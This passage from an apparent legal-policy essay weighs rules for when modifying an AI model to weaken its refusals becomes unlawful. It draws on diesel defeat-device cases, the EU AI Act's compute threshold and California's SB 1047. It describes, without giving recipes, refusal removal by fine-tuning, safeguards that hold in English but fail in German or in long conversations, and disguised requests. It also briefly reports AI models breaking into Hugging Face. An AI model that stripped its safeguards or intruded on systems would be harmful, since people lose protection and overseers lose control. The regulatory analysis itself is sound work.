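The two most developed proposals in this direction address when someone who modifies a general-purpose model should take on the provider's duties under the AI Act. Neither creates an offence, but both have to distinguish important modifications from trivial ones, and both consider doing so by the modifications' effects.

Hacker and Holweg describe an approach they call risk-based, which presumes that all fine-tuning is potentially substantial unless thorough tests show that the model's risks have not materially changed. The modifier would have to run the tests before deployment and keep records detailed enough for a regulator to check. The approach starts from this presumption because even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly, so a small dataset or a small number of altered weights does not show that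 a change is safe.

Hacker and Holweg don't adopt this approach, because many firms that fine-tune models lack the staff or expertise to run such evaluations. They prefer a test that combines the amount of computing with a simpler review of likely consequences. They also suggest that the maker test the base model on standard benchmarks and publish the results, and that the modifier test the adapted version in the setting where people will use it. That would suit a safeguard rule well, since the modifier would already have the base model's results for comparison.

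Their account of a substantial change also lets gains offset some losses. A modification that improves several kinds of risk and worsens one could count as insubstantial if the improvements matter most for the system's purpose. A rule on safeguards should not copy this. Suppose a model starts at 5% in each of four categories of harmful request, and a modification lowers three of them to 2% but raises the fourth, help with weapons, to 26%. The average is now 8%, the same as the hospital's. This model would stay within a margin that applied only to the average, so the law would also need a margin for each serious category.

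The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has published a more mathematical proposal by outside experts. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider when a model has changed so much that the law should treat it as a new one. Their preferred method scores the original and altered models on four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences, ignoring their direction. If the scores go from 60, 70, 50 and 40 to 62, 69, 50 and 40, the distance is 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3. The altered model would count as distinct if the distance exceeded a threshold, which they deliberately leave unset because they consider it a policy choice. The European Commission (2025) says that the series of studies that includes this one informed its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models.

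As it stands, this measure would fail badly as a definition of impairment. It scores what a model can do, not whether it will refuse to do it. The unrestricted model can write the same letters and solve the same problems as before, so its distance from the original would be close to zero. The measure also ignores the direction of change, so a model that had become safer would count as changed just as much as one that had become more dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and suggest adding a profile of a model's propensities (its tendencies, as opposed to its abilities), but they leave this to future work.

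They also discuss comparing the two models' answers one by one, using a score that runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement and corrects for agreement by chance. They think this is less suitable for detecting broad changes because the result depends heavily on the questions. That dependence is useful for assessing safeguards, because if the questions are harmful requests, the comparison shows which refusals have disappeared, and a regulator can see whether they concern insults or explosives.

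### Harm, motive and the careless modifier

The argument for the second view is that it regulates what people are worried about, which is a model giving instructions it used to withhold. Changing the weights doesn't harm anyone by itself. A rule about the harmful-answer rate covers fine-tuning, direct editing of the weights and methods that nobody has invented yet, so the regulator doesn't have to keep updating a list of covered methods. It also leaves modifiers free to change anything as long as the resulting model still refuses harmful requests. If the test covers the whole system, a hospital that made up for weaker refusals with a good filter of its own would pass.

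Under the second view, the regulator also does not have to prove a motive. Someone who removes refusals on purpose can always say they wanted a more helpful assistant or better fiction. That explanation makes no difference, just as a temperature window's usefulness for keeping valves clean did not change its effect on emissions.

The rule's disregard for motive is also the main objection to it. The games studio wanted dark stories and ended up with a model that answers 20% of harmful requests. Another modifier might try to weaken the refusals, do it badly and also reach 20%. The rule treats both the same, although most people would want to punish only the second. Such strict rules are easier to accept when they apply to carmakers, which are large firms with laboratories and an approval process, than when they apply to a hobbyist who adapts a model over a weekend.

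Part of the objection disappears if the law separates the definition from the penalty. The law could use measured loss to determine whether a model is impaired and whether its publisher must repair or withdraw it. Fines could then depend on what the publisher knew, as liability for tampering after sale does under the Clean Air Act. This seems fair to the studio, whose accidentally impaired model is as dangerous to the public as a deliberately impaired one. But every modifier who wants to be sure of complying would still have to run a safety test, including people who only store a model at lower precision so that it fits on a laptop. A small exemption for private use would help, since most of the danger comes from models that other people can access.

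### What "normal use" could mean

*GSMB Invest* concerned cold days and mountain roads, which everyone agreed were normal driving conditions. A general-purpose model has no such obvious range of normal conditions. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that these models have no "intended purpose" in the sense the AI Act uses for high-risk systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, also describes their purpose as harder to discern.

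The test should consist of harmful requests. Sampling what users really ask would be the most literal approach, but most users ask for nothing harmful, so the sample would hide almost any loss of protection. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the original chat model gives harmful answers to 0.005% of all requests and the unrestricted model to 0.09%, a rise of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The vehicle definitions suggest testing with harmful requests because they refer to conditions that one can reasonably expect, however rare, and anyone who publishes a chat model can expect some harmful requests. "Normal use" should determine how the tester writes them, for example in which languages and at what length.

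On this reading, the temperature window has a close counterpart in AI. Suppose a modified model refuses reliably in English but answers many of the same requests in German, or late in a long conversation. Its safeguards work fully only within a certain range, as the Caddy's emission controls did. A European regulator that followed the Court would test the model in the languages and settings usual in the EU, even if the maker's published benchmark used only short English questions. EPA can already do something similar, since it may test a car under any conditions that drivers can reasonably expect.

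Normal use can also depend on the product. The American motorcycle rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.409-78*, covers only "normal urban" operation. Similarly, a regulator could test a model that runs only inside a hospital using only harmful requests that staff or patients might plausibly make, such as questions about lethal doses. If the hospital publishes the weights, limiting the test this way no longer makes sense, because strangers can use them for anything.

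Disguised requests, in which the user hides a harmful question behind a false pretext, are more difficult. They are foreseeable for any public model, so leaving them out would make the test too lenient, but an inventive enough tester can probably trick the original model too. Comparing the original with the modified version solves much of this problem, because both receive the same requests and only the difference counts. Retraining by the next user is a new modification, and the person who does it should answer for the result.

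### The four models under this view

The verdicts depend on how the law expresses the margin and on whether the tester runs the weights alone or the whole system. The table compares two illustrative limits, a margin of five percentage points and a rule that lets the rate no more than double.

| Invented example | What the tester runs | Change in harmful-answer rate | Five-point margin | Rate may at most double |
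|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model | Weights | Up 3 points (1.6 times) | Lawful | Lawful |
| Fiction model | Weights | Up 15 points (4 times) | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Unrestricted model | Weights | Up 85 points (18 times) | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Unfiltered deployment | Weights | None | Lawful | Lawful |
| Unfiltered deployment | Whole system | Up 4 points (5 times) | Lawful | Unlawful |

If the tester runs only the weights, the unfiltered deployment passes whatever the margin, because its operator did not change them. The Joint Research Centre study has the same gap, since it treats prompts and surrounding software as outside the model and leaves open how far a regulator should take them into account. The American vehicle definition supports including them, because it protects the whole emission control system.

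Testing the whole system every time would create a different gap. If the studio ran its fiction model behind the maker's filter, and the filter still caught four in five harmful answers, the system would answer only 4% of harmful requests, less than the original chat model answers without a filter. But if the studio then uploaded the weights, anyone could run the model without the filter, and it would answer 20% of harmful requests. The sensible course is to test what the modifier hands over, which is the weights when someone publishes a model and the complete system when someone offers a service.

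Even a test of the whole system doesn't settle whether the unfiltered deployment is unlawful. A margin in percentage points would have to lie between three and four to forbid that deployment and still allow the hospital model, so the safety test would have to be very precise. The doubling rule separates the two easily but is too strict for very safe systems, where it would make a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% unlawful. A law could require both a large ratio and a minimum rise in points, but the minimum would still have to be below four to cover the unfiltered deployment.

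The fiction model passes the first view's ban on disabling but fails both limits here. Whether it should fail depends on what the tester counts as a harmful answer. If half of the answers that make up its 20% only portray villains and give no usable help, a stricter count would lower its rate to 10%. The model would then be exactly at both limits, and lawful, provided that the answers in the original's 5% all gave real help. The unrestricted model fails whichever way the tester counts, so safety researchers would again need an exemption.

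## Third view: ask what the modification was for

Under the third view, a modification is unlawful because of its aim. Someone breaks the rule by training a model to stop refusing harmful requests, but not by weakening its refusals accidentally, even if the resulting models are equally unsafe. The fullest judicial discussion of such a test is in an English decision of July 2026 about diesel cars. The judge found that the EU definition includes a purpose requirement, although the Court of Justice had applied the same definition to the Caddy's temperature window without requiring a purpose.

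### The English diesel judgment

About 1.6 million owners of diesel vehicles sued carmakers in the High Court in London. The court examined their claims through 20 sample vehicles from five lead makers: Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The owners alleged that the vehicles had roughly 40 defeat devices, many of which reduced nitrogen oxide controls in cold weather, at altitude or under hard acceleration.

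In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, the judge (Cockerill, 2026) held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the official test or of the conditions just around it. It must also be one that "objectively operates with the purpose" of making the emission controls work better in the test than on the road. The vehicle owners therefore could not win just by showing that the controls worked less well outside the test.

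She began with the wording of the EU definition, under which a defeat device senses a condition "for the purpose of" adjusting the emission controls. She concluded that this could only mean making the controls behave differently from how they behave in the test. A fast reader, she observed, tends to skip the words "for the purpose of" and see a ban on anything that reduces the controls' effectiveness in normal use. The Danish and Dutch translations supported her, since their terms for a defeat device mean "manipulation device". She also thought it unrealistic that legislators would expose makers to criminal penalties for small adjustments with no improper purpose.

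The practical consequences of the owners' reading counted heavily against it. Under it, a slight cut in exhaust recirculation, lasting a moment or two at −10 °C, would be unlawful unless a narrow exception applied. Cockerill thought this would make all, or nearly all, Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels unlawful. The owners also needed a baseline for comparison, and she found none that worked in all cases. In one Mercedes, the recirculation rate varied from zero to about 45% during the test, so there was no single test setting to compare with the road. Even back-to-back laboratory tests of the same car could differ by 10% either way.

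Mercedes wanted a still narrower definition, limited to software that recognises the test itself. Cockerill refused, because a maker could then cheat with software that recognises a slightly wider set of conditions, which she called the "foothills" of the test. She extended the definition to these "boundary devices" and gave two hallmarks. The maker has set the device to operate close to the limits of the test, and there is no good reason for it to start there.

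Most of the allegations failed. According to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the owners, the judge found prohibited devices in three of the 20 vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* reports that every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan failed. The owners did win some points of law. Buyers can sue for damages over a prohibited device, and a maker that relies on an exception, such as protecting the engine from immediate danger, has to prove that the exception applies.

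### Why the judge did not follow *GSMB Invest*

English courts may consider EU rulings made after 2020 but don't have to follow them. The earlier *CLCV* ruling bound the judge, but it concerned software that recognised the approval test, so it was consistent with her narrower definition. *GSMB Invest*, the later case about the Caddy, didn't bind her, and she found that it rested on mistakes.

The most important mistake concerned the cold-start rule. The EU judges had taken this rule from the Austrian court and treated it as confirmation that the emission limits applied in the cold. Cockerill pointed out that diesels are exempt from the cold-start test, which measures carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Their makers only have to tell the approval authority how the treatment system warms up. Petrol cars take the test, but its limits are 15 to 18 times higher than those at warm temperatures.

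She also noted that the EU judges had considered one engine type from one maker and had heard no dispute about which temperatures were normal. In London, experts argued about normal driving for several days. She set the normal range at 3 to 30 °C, at altitudes up to about 600 metres, in case her main ruling was wrong.

She then worked out what would have happened under a wider definition, and another judge in the litigation set out the results in August (Constable, 2026, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*). One of ten alleged devices in the Mercedes cars would have been unlawful, as would three of six in the Peugeot-Citroëns and four of eight in each of the Renault and Nissan groups. By the owners' count, 12 of the 20 vehicles would have contained a prohibited device. Constable lists none for Ford, although the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions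 Group Litigation* (2026), mentions devices in every lead maker's cars. It adds that most of the allegations would have failed even under the wider definition.

The owners' lawyers criticised the narrow definition at once. Leigh Day said Great Britain would become the only significant place in Europe where makers were free to sell cars with such devices. In *The diesel judgment*, the campaign group Mums for Lungs (2026) also blamed the definition for the owners' defeat.

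On 24 July, Constable put the October damages trial on hold for every lead maker except Mercedes, and he gave full reasons two weeks later. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that Cockerill refused permission to appeal on 8 October. The owners can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Leigh Day announced in *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) that they would. Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win* reports that the carmakers have asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs. Mercedes has argued that it owes its customers nothing because they lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

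An AI statute should state which purpose it forbids, because courts can interpret the word "purpose" differently. In this dispute, judges in Luxembourg and London read the same sentence, but only the judge in London required an aim of doing better in the test.

### Proof without a confession

Mercedes called no factual witnesses, so none of its engineers explained in court why the company had built the device that the judge condemned. The device altered the temperature of the engine's coolant, but only within certain ranges of air temperature, oil temperature and air pressure. The official test fell within all of these ranges. A timer switched the device off shortly after the test would have ended.

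According to Constable's summary, Cockerill inferred the device's purpose from how it worked, the lack of a credible explanation from Mercedes' expert, the few available documents and the findings of the German vehicle authority. The owners wanted her to draw broad conclusions from the absence of witnesses, and she refused. A maker's silence could leave the other evidence unanswered, but it didn't prove whatever the owners alleged.

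The coolant device was unlawful even though it may have had no effect on emissions. When testers deactivated it in the sample car, nitrogen oxide emissions in the official test did not change materially, so an effect-based definition would probably have missed it. Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Diesel Emissions litigation* (2026), an account by Mercedes' barristers, reports that one allegation against the company would have succeeded under the owners' definition, but that allegation concerned a function in two of the sample cars, and the coolant device was in only one. A purpose test can therefore cover an attempt that failed, so it is not just a more lenient version of an effect test.

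The same software could be lawful in one company's cars and unlawful in another's, depending on what the engineers knew and wrote down. Some makers had tuned their cars to do especially well in the test, and Cockerill saw no cheating in this if the maker already knew that the car would pass without the tuning. She was more suspicious where engineers had written to each other about getting an "optimised test mode" through and nobody had checked whether the ordinary settings would pass.

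### The signs that a modified model leaves

Copying the English definition would achieve little for AI, since none of the four invented models detects when it is being tested. But its method of judging purpose from outward evidence is useful. An AI rule could forbid any modification whose purpose, judged objectively, was to make a model give harmful help that its safeguards would have blocked.

The training data is often the best evidence of a modification's purpose. A hospital's clinical notes have an obvious use unrelated to refusals, whereas a collection of harmful requests paired with full answers has few uses except to stop a model from refusing. The training objective, meaning the result that training rewards, can be equally good evidence. Both usually stay on the modifier's computers, so a regulator would need legal power to demand them.

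The published description is easier to obtain, and many modifiers announce there that they have removed the refusals. Marketing is also evidence of who the intended customers are, as it was for sellers of delete tunes. But investigators should read such language carefully, because "uncensored" can mean that a model will explain how to make a weapon, or only that it will discuss politics and write sex scenes for adults.

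The most convincing sign is a change that serves no other function, which corresponds to the English judge's second hallmark. Suppose a modified model has gained no new knowledge, language or style, and differs from the original only in answering requests that the original refused. The modifier can then hardly claim that the loss of refusals was a side effect, because the modification had no other effect. This evidence is also harder to disguise than a description, which the modifier can rewrite in a minute.

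The United Kingdom has used similar language for AI. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contained an offence covering image generators "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse material. These words separate a general image model, which a criminal might misuse, from a version that someone has tuned for abuse. Because the offence concerns the tool, an investigator can examine how someone built it without having to catch a user making images. An offence of possession needs a separate rule on what the accused must know, because someone who downloads a hundred models in one batch may not know what each one is for, unlike the person who tuned it.

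A purpose test is unusually easy to apply here because a model tuned to produce such images has no ordinary market. A chat model's refusals, by contrast, cover chemistry, computer security and medicine, where the same answer can help a student or a criminal. Someone who modifies a model to reduce refusals in those fields will often have a believable innocent reason.

### The case for judging purpose

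The main advantage of the third view is that it spares people who weaken safeguards by accident. The hospital wanted a model that writes good clinical notes, and nothing in its data or documents would suggest otherwise. It would not have to run a safety test to stay within the law, because it knew its aim before it started.

The rule also matches ordinary ideas of blame. Most people distinguish between someone who deliberately breaks a lock and someone who damages it while repainting the door. The distinction matters most if the penalties are criminal, which was one of the English judge's reasons for requiring a purpose.

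Her doubts about measurement apply less to AI models. She faced ageing cars, road tests in changing weather and no agreed baseline. AI regulators can test a modified model against its original, so they have less need to rely on the purpose of the modification.

### Reckless, mixed and anonymous modifiers

A pure purpose test lets reckless people escape liability. Suppose a company trains a chat model on millions of unfiltered forum posts to make it sound more natural. One of its engineers warns that the model will probably stop refusing harmful requests, but the company skips the safety test and publishes the model anyway. Under this test, the company has done nothing unlawful because it never aimed to remove the refusals, even though the model is as dangerous as one whose refusals someone removed on purpose.

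The law could close this gap by holding publishers to a lower standard, such as the "should know" standard that applies to sellers of car parts. But publishers would then have to find out what their changes had done, and only people who modify models for private use would keep the freedom from testing that made the rule attractive. That may be a reasonable tradeoff, but the rule would then combine the second and third views.

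A modification can also have more than one purpose. The device in the Peugeot-Citroën cars was a mode that split each main injection of fuel in two. Constable reports Cockerill's finding that its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot. But it switched on only when seven conditions coincided, as they did in the motorway part of the official test, and a timer limited how long it ran. In road tests it operated for one second. Cockerill held that it was a defeat device because it was designed to give the best results in the test, even though its main purpose was innocent.

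An AI statute would have to specify how large a part a forbidden purpose must play for a modification to be unlawful. A sole-purpose requirement would be easy to evade, because a modifier could add some poetry to the training data and claim a second purpose. But if any forbidden purpose were enough, one careless message from a junior employee could make a large and useful project unlawful. A middle course is to ask whether the modifier would have made this particular change without the forbidden purpose. This test would clear a company that trained its model to stop refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, even if the model also stopped refusing some requests it should refuse.

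Purpose is harder to prove when the upload is anonymous. If an unknown account publishes a set of weights with no description, a regulator has no messages to read and no uploader or customers to interview. It can still test the model, but a high rate of harmful answers doesn't show whether the uploader was malicious or careless. The rule would also make this worse, because people who now advertise that they have removed the refusals would have a reason to write bland descriptions instead. A host could still take the model down if the law required proof of purpose for punishment but not for removal.

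### The four models under this view

The verdicts assume that the rule forbids changes aimed at obtaining harmful help and that an investigator can see the modifier's records.

| Invented example | What the evidence would suggest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital model (5% to 8%) | Training on clinical notes to write better notes | Lawful |
| Fiction model (5% to 20%) | Training on dark stories, with an unclear attitude to the lost refusals | Probably lawful, depending on the stories and the advertising |
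| Unrestricted model (5% to 90%) | No change except the end of refusals | Unlawful |
| Unfiltered deployment (1% to 5%) | A deliberate act whose reason the system doesn't reveal | Depends on the operator's reason |

If the legal test is the immediate purpose of the change, the unrestricted model is unlawful. A safety researcher who builds the same model to study it also intends to remove its refusals, and so would need an exemption for authorised testing. If the test were the ultimate purpose instead, nearly everyone who removed refusals could claim to be doing research.

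Whether the unfiltered deployment is lawful depends on the operator's purpose, which is a fact outside the model. It would be lawful to switch off the filter because it was slow or because it kept blocking nurses' questions about overdoses, but unlawful to do so to attract customers looking for weapons advice, even though the two systems give identical answers.

The fiction model is the hard case because the studio did want to remove some refusals. A model that won't describe a murder is useless for crime stories. If the training stories only portray violent people, the loss of other refusals looks like an accident. But if many of the stories contain working instructions with little plot, a court could reasonably conclude that the instructions were part of the purpose.

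The studio's conduct after training matters too. Suppose it measured the 20% rate, saw that half of those answers gave real help with crimes, and then advertised the model as a writer that never says no. The purpose of the training may have been innocent, but a court could find the forbidden purpose in the decision to publish if the law treats publication as a separate act.

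## Fourth view: set a limit on the size of the modification

Under the fourth view, the law limits the amount of computing used for a modification, and anyone who exceeds the limit takes on legal duties. Nobody has to find out what the modifier wanted or how the finished model behaves. The leading example comes from the EU's AI Act, which places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider.

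### The one-third criterion

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model noticeably, in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

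For modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set fixed limits in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. If the original model carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The Commission's spring 2025 consultation draft had a second test. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if its modification pushed the model's total training compute past 10^25 operations. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and a modifier added 2 × 10^24. The total would pass 10^25, although the modification is only 22% of the original. Hacker and Holweg liked this test because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the heavier duties by dividing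 the work among themselves. The final rules for modifiers leave it out.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The word "indicative" also leaves room for a regulator to argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing the removal took. But the European Commission says more simply, in its published answers to common questions, that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing.

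The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience requires it, but its website still has the July 2025 text. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

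### What a modifier owes above the limit

A modifier who crosses the limit commits no offence but becomes a provider, and must document the modification, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the new training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the modifier releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and basic information about them, only the copyright policy and the data summary are required, and neither concerns whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

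The duties are much heavier if the original model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The modified model then also counts as carrying systemic risk, and its new provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Exceeding the limit would oblige the new provider to examine the safeguards only if the original model carries systemic risk.

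Very few modifiers are likely to reach the limit. Reporting on the consultation draft, Out-Law News, a service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, said the AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission describes the final criterion as "primarily forward-looking", since modifications may use more computing in future. That is plausible given an estimate, cited by Hacker and Holweg, that 40% of the computing for OpenAI's o1 may have come after pre-training. A modifier who did that much work on somebody else's model would use two-thirds as much computing as the original training, twice the limit.

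### Working out the limit

For many language models, the guidelines allow the number of operations to be estimated as about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it trains on. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

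Suppose the chat model in the four invented examples has 8 billion parameters and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The hospital then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of clinical notes.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| One-third limit | 7.2 × 10^23 ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Hospital's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 10 million | 4.8 × 10^17 |

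The hospital's fine-tuning would have to be about 500,000 times larger to reach the limit. Since the modification doesn't change the number of parameters, the limit amounts to a third of the original model's training tokens, so the hospital would need 5 trillion tokens of notes. Under the fallback figure of 3.3 × 10^22, the fine-tuning would still have to be nearly 70,000 times larger.

A modifier can also estimate the number of operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Eight H100s, a common AI chip, each running at half the top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would finish the hospital's fine-tuning in about two minutes but would need almost two years to reach the limit.

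The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. For most models, it counts only the computing that directly updates the weights, but for models with systemic risk it also counts work such as generating private training data. Safety tests don't count, so running them doesn't bring a modifier closer to the limit.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature had passed a rule of this kind a year earlier. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would have become the developer of a new covered model. These figures would have applied until 2027, when a state agency would have started setting the computing thresholds.

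The bill treated smaller modifications differently than the EU guidelines did. Below the fine-tuning threshold, the modified version counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that its derivatives didn't pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The size of the modification determined which company was responsible for the result. This gave makers of open-weight models a reason to worry about small modifications that they couldn't see or prevent.

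Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection applies even more strongly to modifications, which are usually tiny compared with the original training.

### The case for counting operations

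A computing limit lets modifiers work out whether a modification is allowed before they start, which none of the first three views can do for trained refusals. The hospital knows how many tokens its notes contain, so it can calculate how much computing the training will use without a safety test or a lawyer's opinion on its motives. A regulator can check the figure against training logs or the bill from a cloud provider, and two inspectors should get roughly the same result.

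The limit also spares small firms. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the example limit is about $270,000 of computing. Anyone who spends that much on a single modification can probably afford to document it. Because the limit rises with the size of the original model, a firm doesn't gain or lose by choosing a smaller one.

The Commission wanted to know when a modified model differs enough from its original to need its own documentation, and the amount of new training is a reasonable indicator of that. The Commission did not write the criterion to detect disabled safeguards, so the guidelines shouldn't be faulted for missing them.

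### Why a lower limit would not help

Legislators couldn't make the same method work for safeguards by choosing a much lower limit, because harmful modifications aren't generally larger than harmless ones. Suppose the person who made the unrestricted model used 1 million tokens, a tenth of the hospital's amount. Any limit low enough to cover that model would also cover the hospital's. A company that trained the model on 6 trillion tokens of legal texts while preserving its refusals would exceed even the Commission's limit.

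Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the amount of computing used to modify a model as a proxy for the change in its behaviour, but they point out that adding skills or knowledge is much harder than removing them. The same number of operations can therefore have very different effects, depending on what the modifier is trying to do. The training method also matters, since some methods achieve a similar change with far less computing. For quantization, computing is not a useful measure.

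They propose an experiment to test whether any proxy works. Researchers would apply one type of modification to several models at different strengths, measure how much each model's abilities changed, and set a limit only if strength predicted the change. A regulator could run the same experiment but measure the rate of harmful answers instead of abilities. It might find a usable limit for quantization, where the strength is easy to state. For fine-tuning, the content of the data would probably matter more than the amount.

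### Compute and consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg want to keep the one-third limit but add a second test, a combination they call "compute and consequence scanning". A modifier would become a provider if the modification exceeded the limit or if an informed review of its likely consequences revealed a major risk. In either case, the modifier could avoid this by producing extensive evidence to the contrary. They accept that very few modifications would reach one third, but argue that the limit can be this high because the second test always accompanies it.

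The review draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and ranking them by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice them. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally raise no concern, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files probably would. Under the same review, a user could train the model on well-curated industrial data but not on hate speech.

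This second test covers cases that a computing limit misses. Hacker and Holweg say that changing a model's weights to get around its refusals would typically make the modifier a provider, even if the change took very little computing. They also apply the review to changes to system instructions and filters, which involve no training.

The review is difficult because it requires someone to predict harm, and careful people can disagree about what counts as "major". In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a person of a crime. They consider this a substantial modification. In another, a maintenance assistant searches outdated manuals and workers get hurt. They would not make its operator a provider, because the error lies in the surrounding system and liability law already deals with it. For document searches of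 this kind, they reserve provider status for catastrophic risks. This distinction is defensible, but someone modifying a model would struggle to infer it from the word "major".

A regulator could make the review easier to check by requiring the modifier to answer fixed questions in writing before release, such as whether the training data pairs harmful requests with full answers and whether the modifier describes the model as refusing less often. An inspector could compare the replies with the data and the description. But these questions largely repeat the signs of purpose from the third view, so they would identify deliberate removal better than accidental loss.

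The test is most likely to fail when safety features are lost by accident. Even a small modification can have large effects, so weaker refusals are arguably foreseeable whenever anyone fine-tunes a model. If the review has to consider that general risk, every modifier must test its model, as under the risk-based approach that Hacker and Holweg rejected. They already come close to that approach for training that relies on people's or another model's ratings of the answers, because they treat the modifier as a provider unless validation shows that the risks have stayed stable.

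The review would be better used to decide who has to run a safety test. The hospital could answer the questions and stop there, while the games studio, whose training data is full of violence, would have to measure its model's harmful-answer rate. Judgement would then affect only how much testing is required, and whether the safeguards were still adequate would depend on the measured result. The hospital's three-point rise would go unnoticed, but that is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of sparing thousands of similar modifiers the test.

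### The four models under this view

The table uses the 8-billion-parameter model from the example and invented amounts of training data. "Duties" means that the modifier becomes a provider.

| Invented example | Training tokens | Size relative to the limit | One-third limit alone | With consequence scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model | 10 million | 500,000 times below | No duties | Probably no duties |
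| Fiction model | 50 million | 100,000 times below | No duties | Depends on the stories |
| Unrestricted model | 1 million | 5 million times below | No duties | Duties |
| Unfiltered deployment | None | No training | No duties | Probably no duties |

The size limit alone does not distinguish between the four modifiers. Of the three modifications that involved training, the one that produced the unrestricted model is the furthest below the limit. Consequence scanning distinguishes that model from the hospital's. The result for the fiction model is uncertain because a reviewer would have to judge from the stories whether the model was likely to give real help with crimes. The unfiltered deployment probably passes, unless the reviewer compares it with the filtered system.

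Even where the scan works, the resulting duties don't address the disabled safeguards. The example model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so the Act doesn't presume that it carries systemic risk. If the person who removed its refusals became a provider and published the result under an open-source licence, the guidelines would require a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. That person could meet both duties and leave the model online. To use this test against disabled safeguards, a legislator would have to attach a different duty to it, such as restoring the refusals or withdrawing the model.

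## Fifth view: regulate release and use, and leave modification alone

Two groups doubt that it is worth distinguishing lawful from unlawful modifications. One would punish people who use models to do harm or who distribute dangerous models. The other would make the original developer responsible for ensuring that strangers can't easily turn a released model to harmful uses. A legislature could adopt both policies, and modifying a model would remain lawful under either.

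### The case for open models

Many supporters of open models point out that fraud, harassment and bomb-making are crimes whatever software the criminal used. The developer of a popular program for removing refusals made this argument to NPR in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In his view, a model processes and retrieves information much as a search engine does, and criminals use it as they use other tools. He objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable for everyone else. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

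Models without refusals also have legitimate uses. People interviewed for the same report mentioned catching criminals, computer security research, and police simulations of terrorist attacks. More generally, open models let outsiders do safety research that a closed model's maker could prevent, and let small firms compete. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by American models, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*.

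If the law punishes only harmful use, it acts late, which may be tolerable for fraud but not for a weapon that could kill thousands. Harmful use is also hard to detect when a model runs on someone's own computer, because neither the developer nor the police can see the requests. Williams and colleagues find a similar problem with relying on tort law, under which victims sue for damages. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, but the threat of a lawsuit may not make people who modify models careful enough beforehand.

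### Licences that restrict use

A developer can adopt the same approach by contract. The best-known licences of this type are the Open Responsible AI Licenses, or OpenRAIL. The image model Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 under one of them, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model but forbids uses such as exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, modified or not, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

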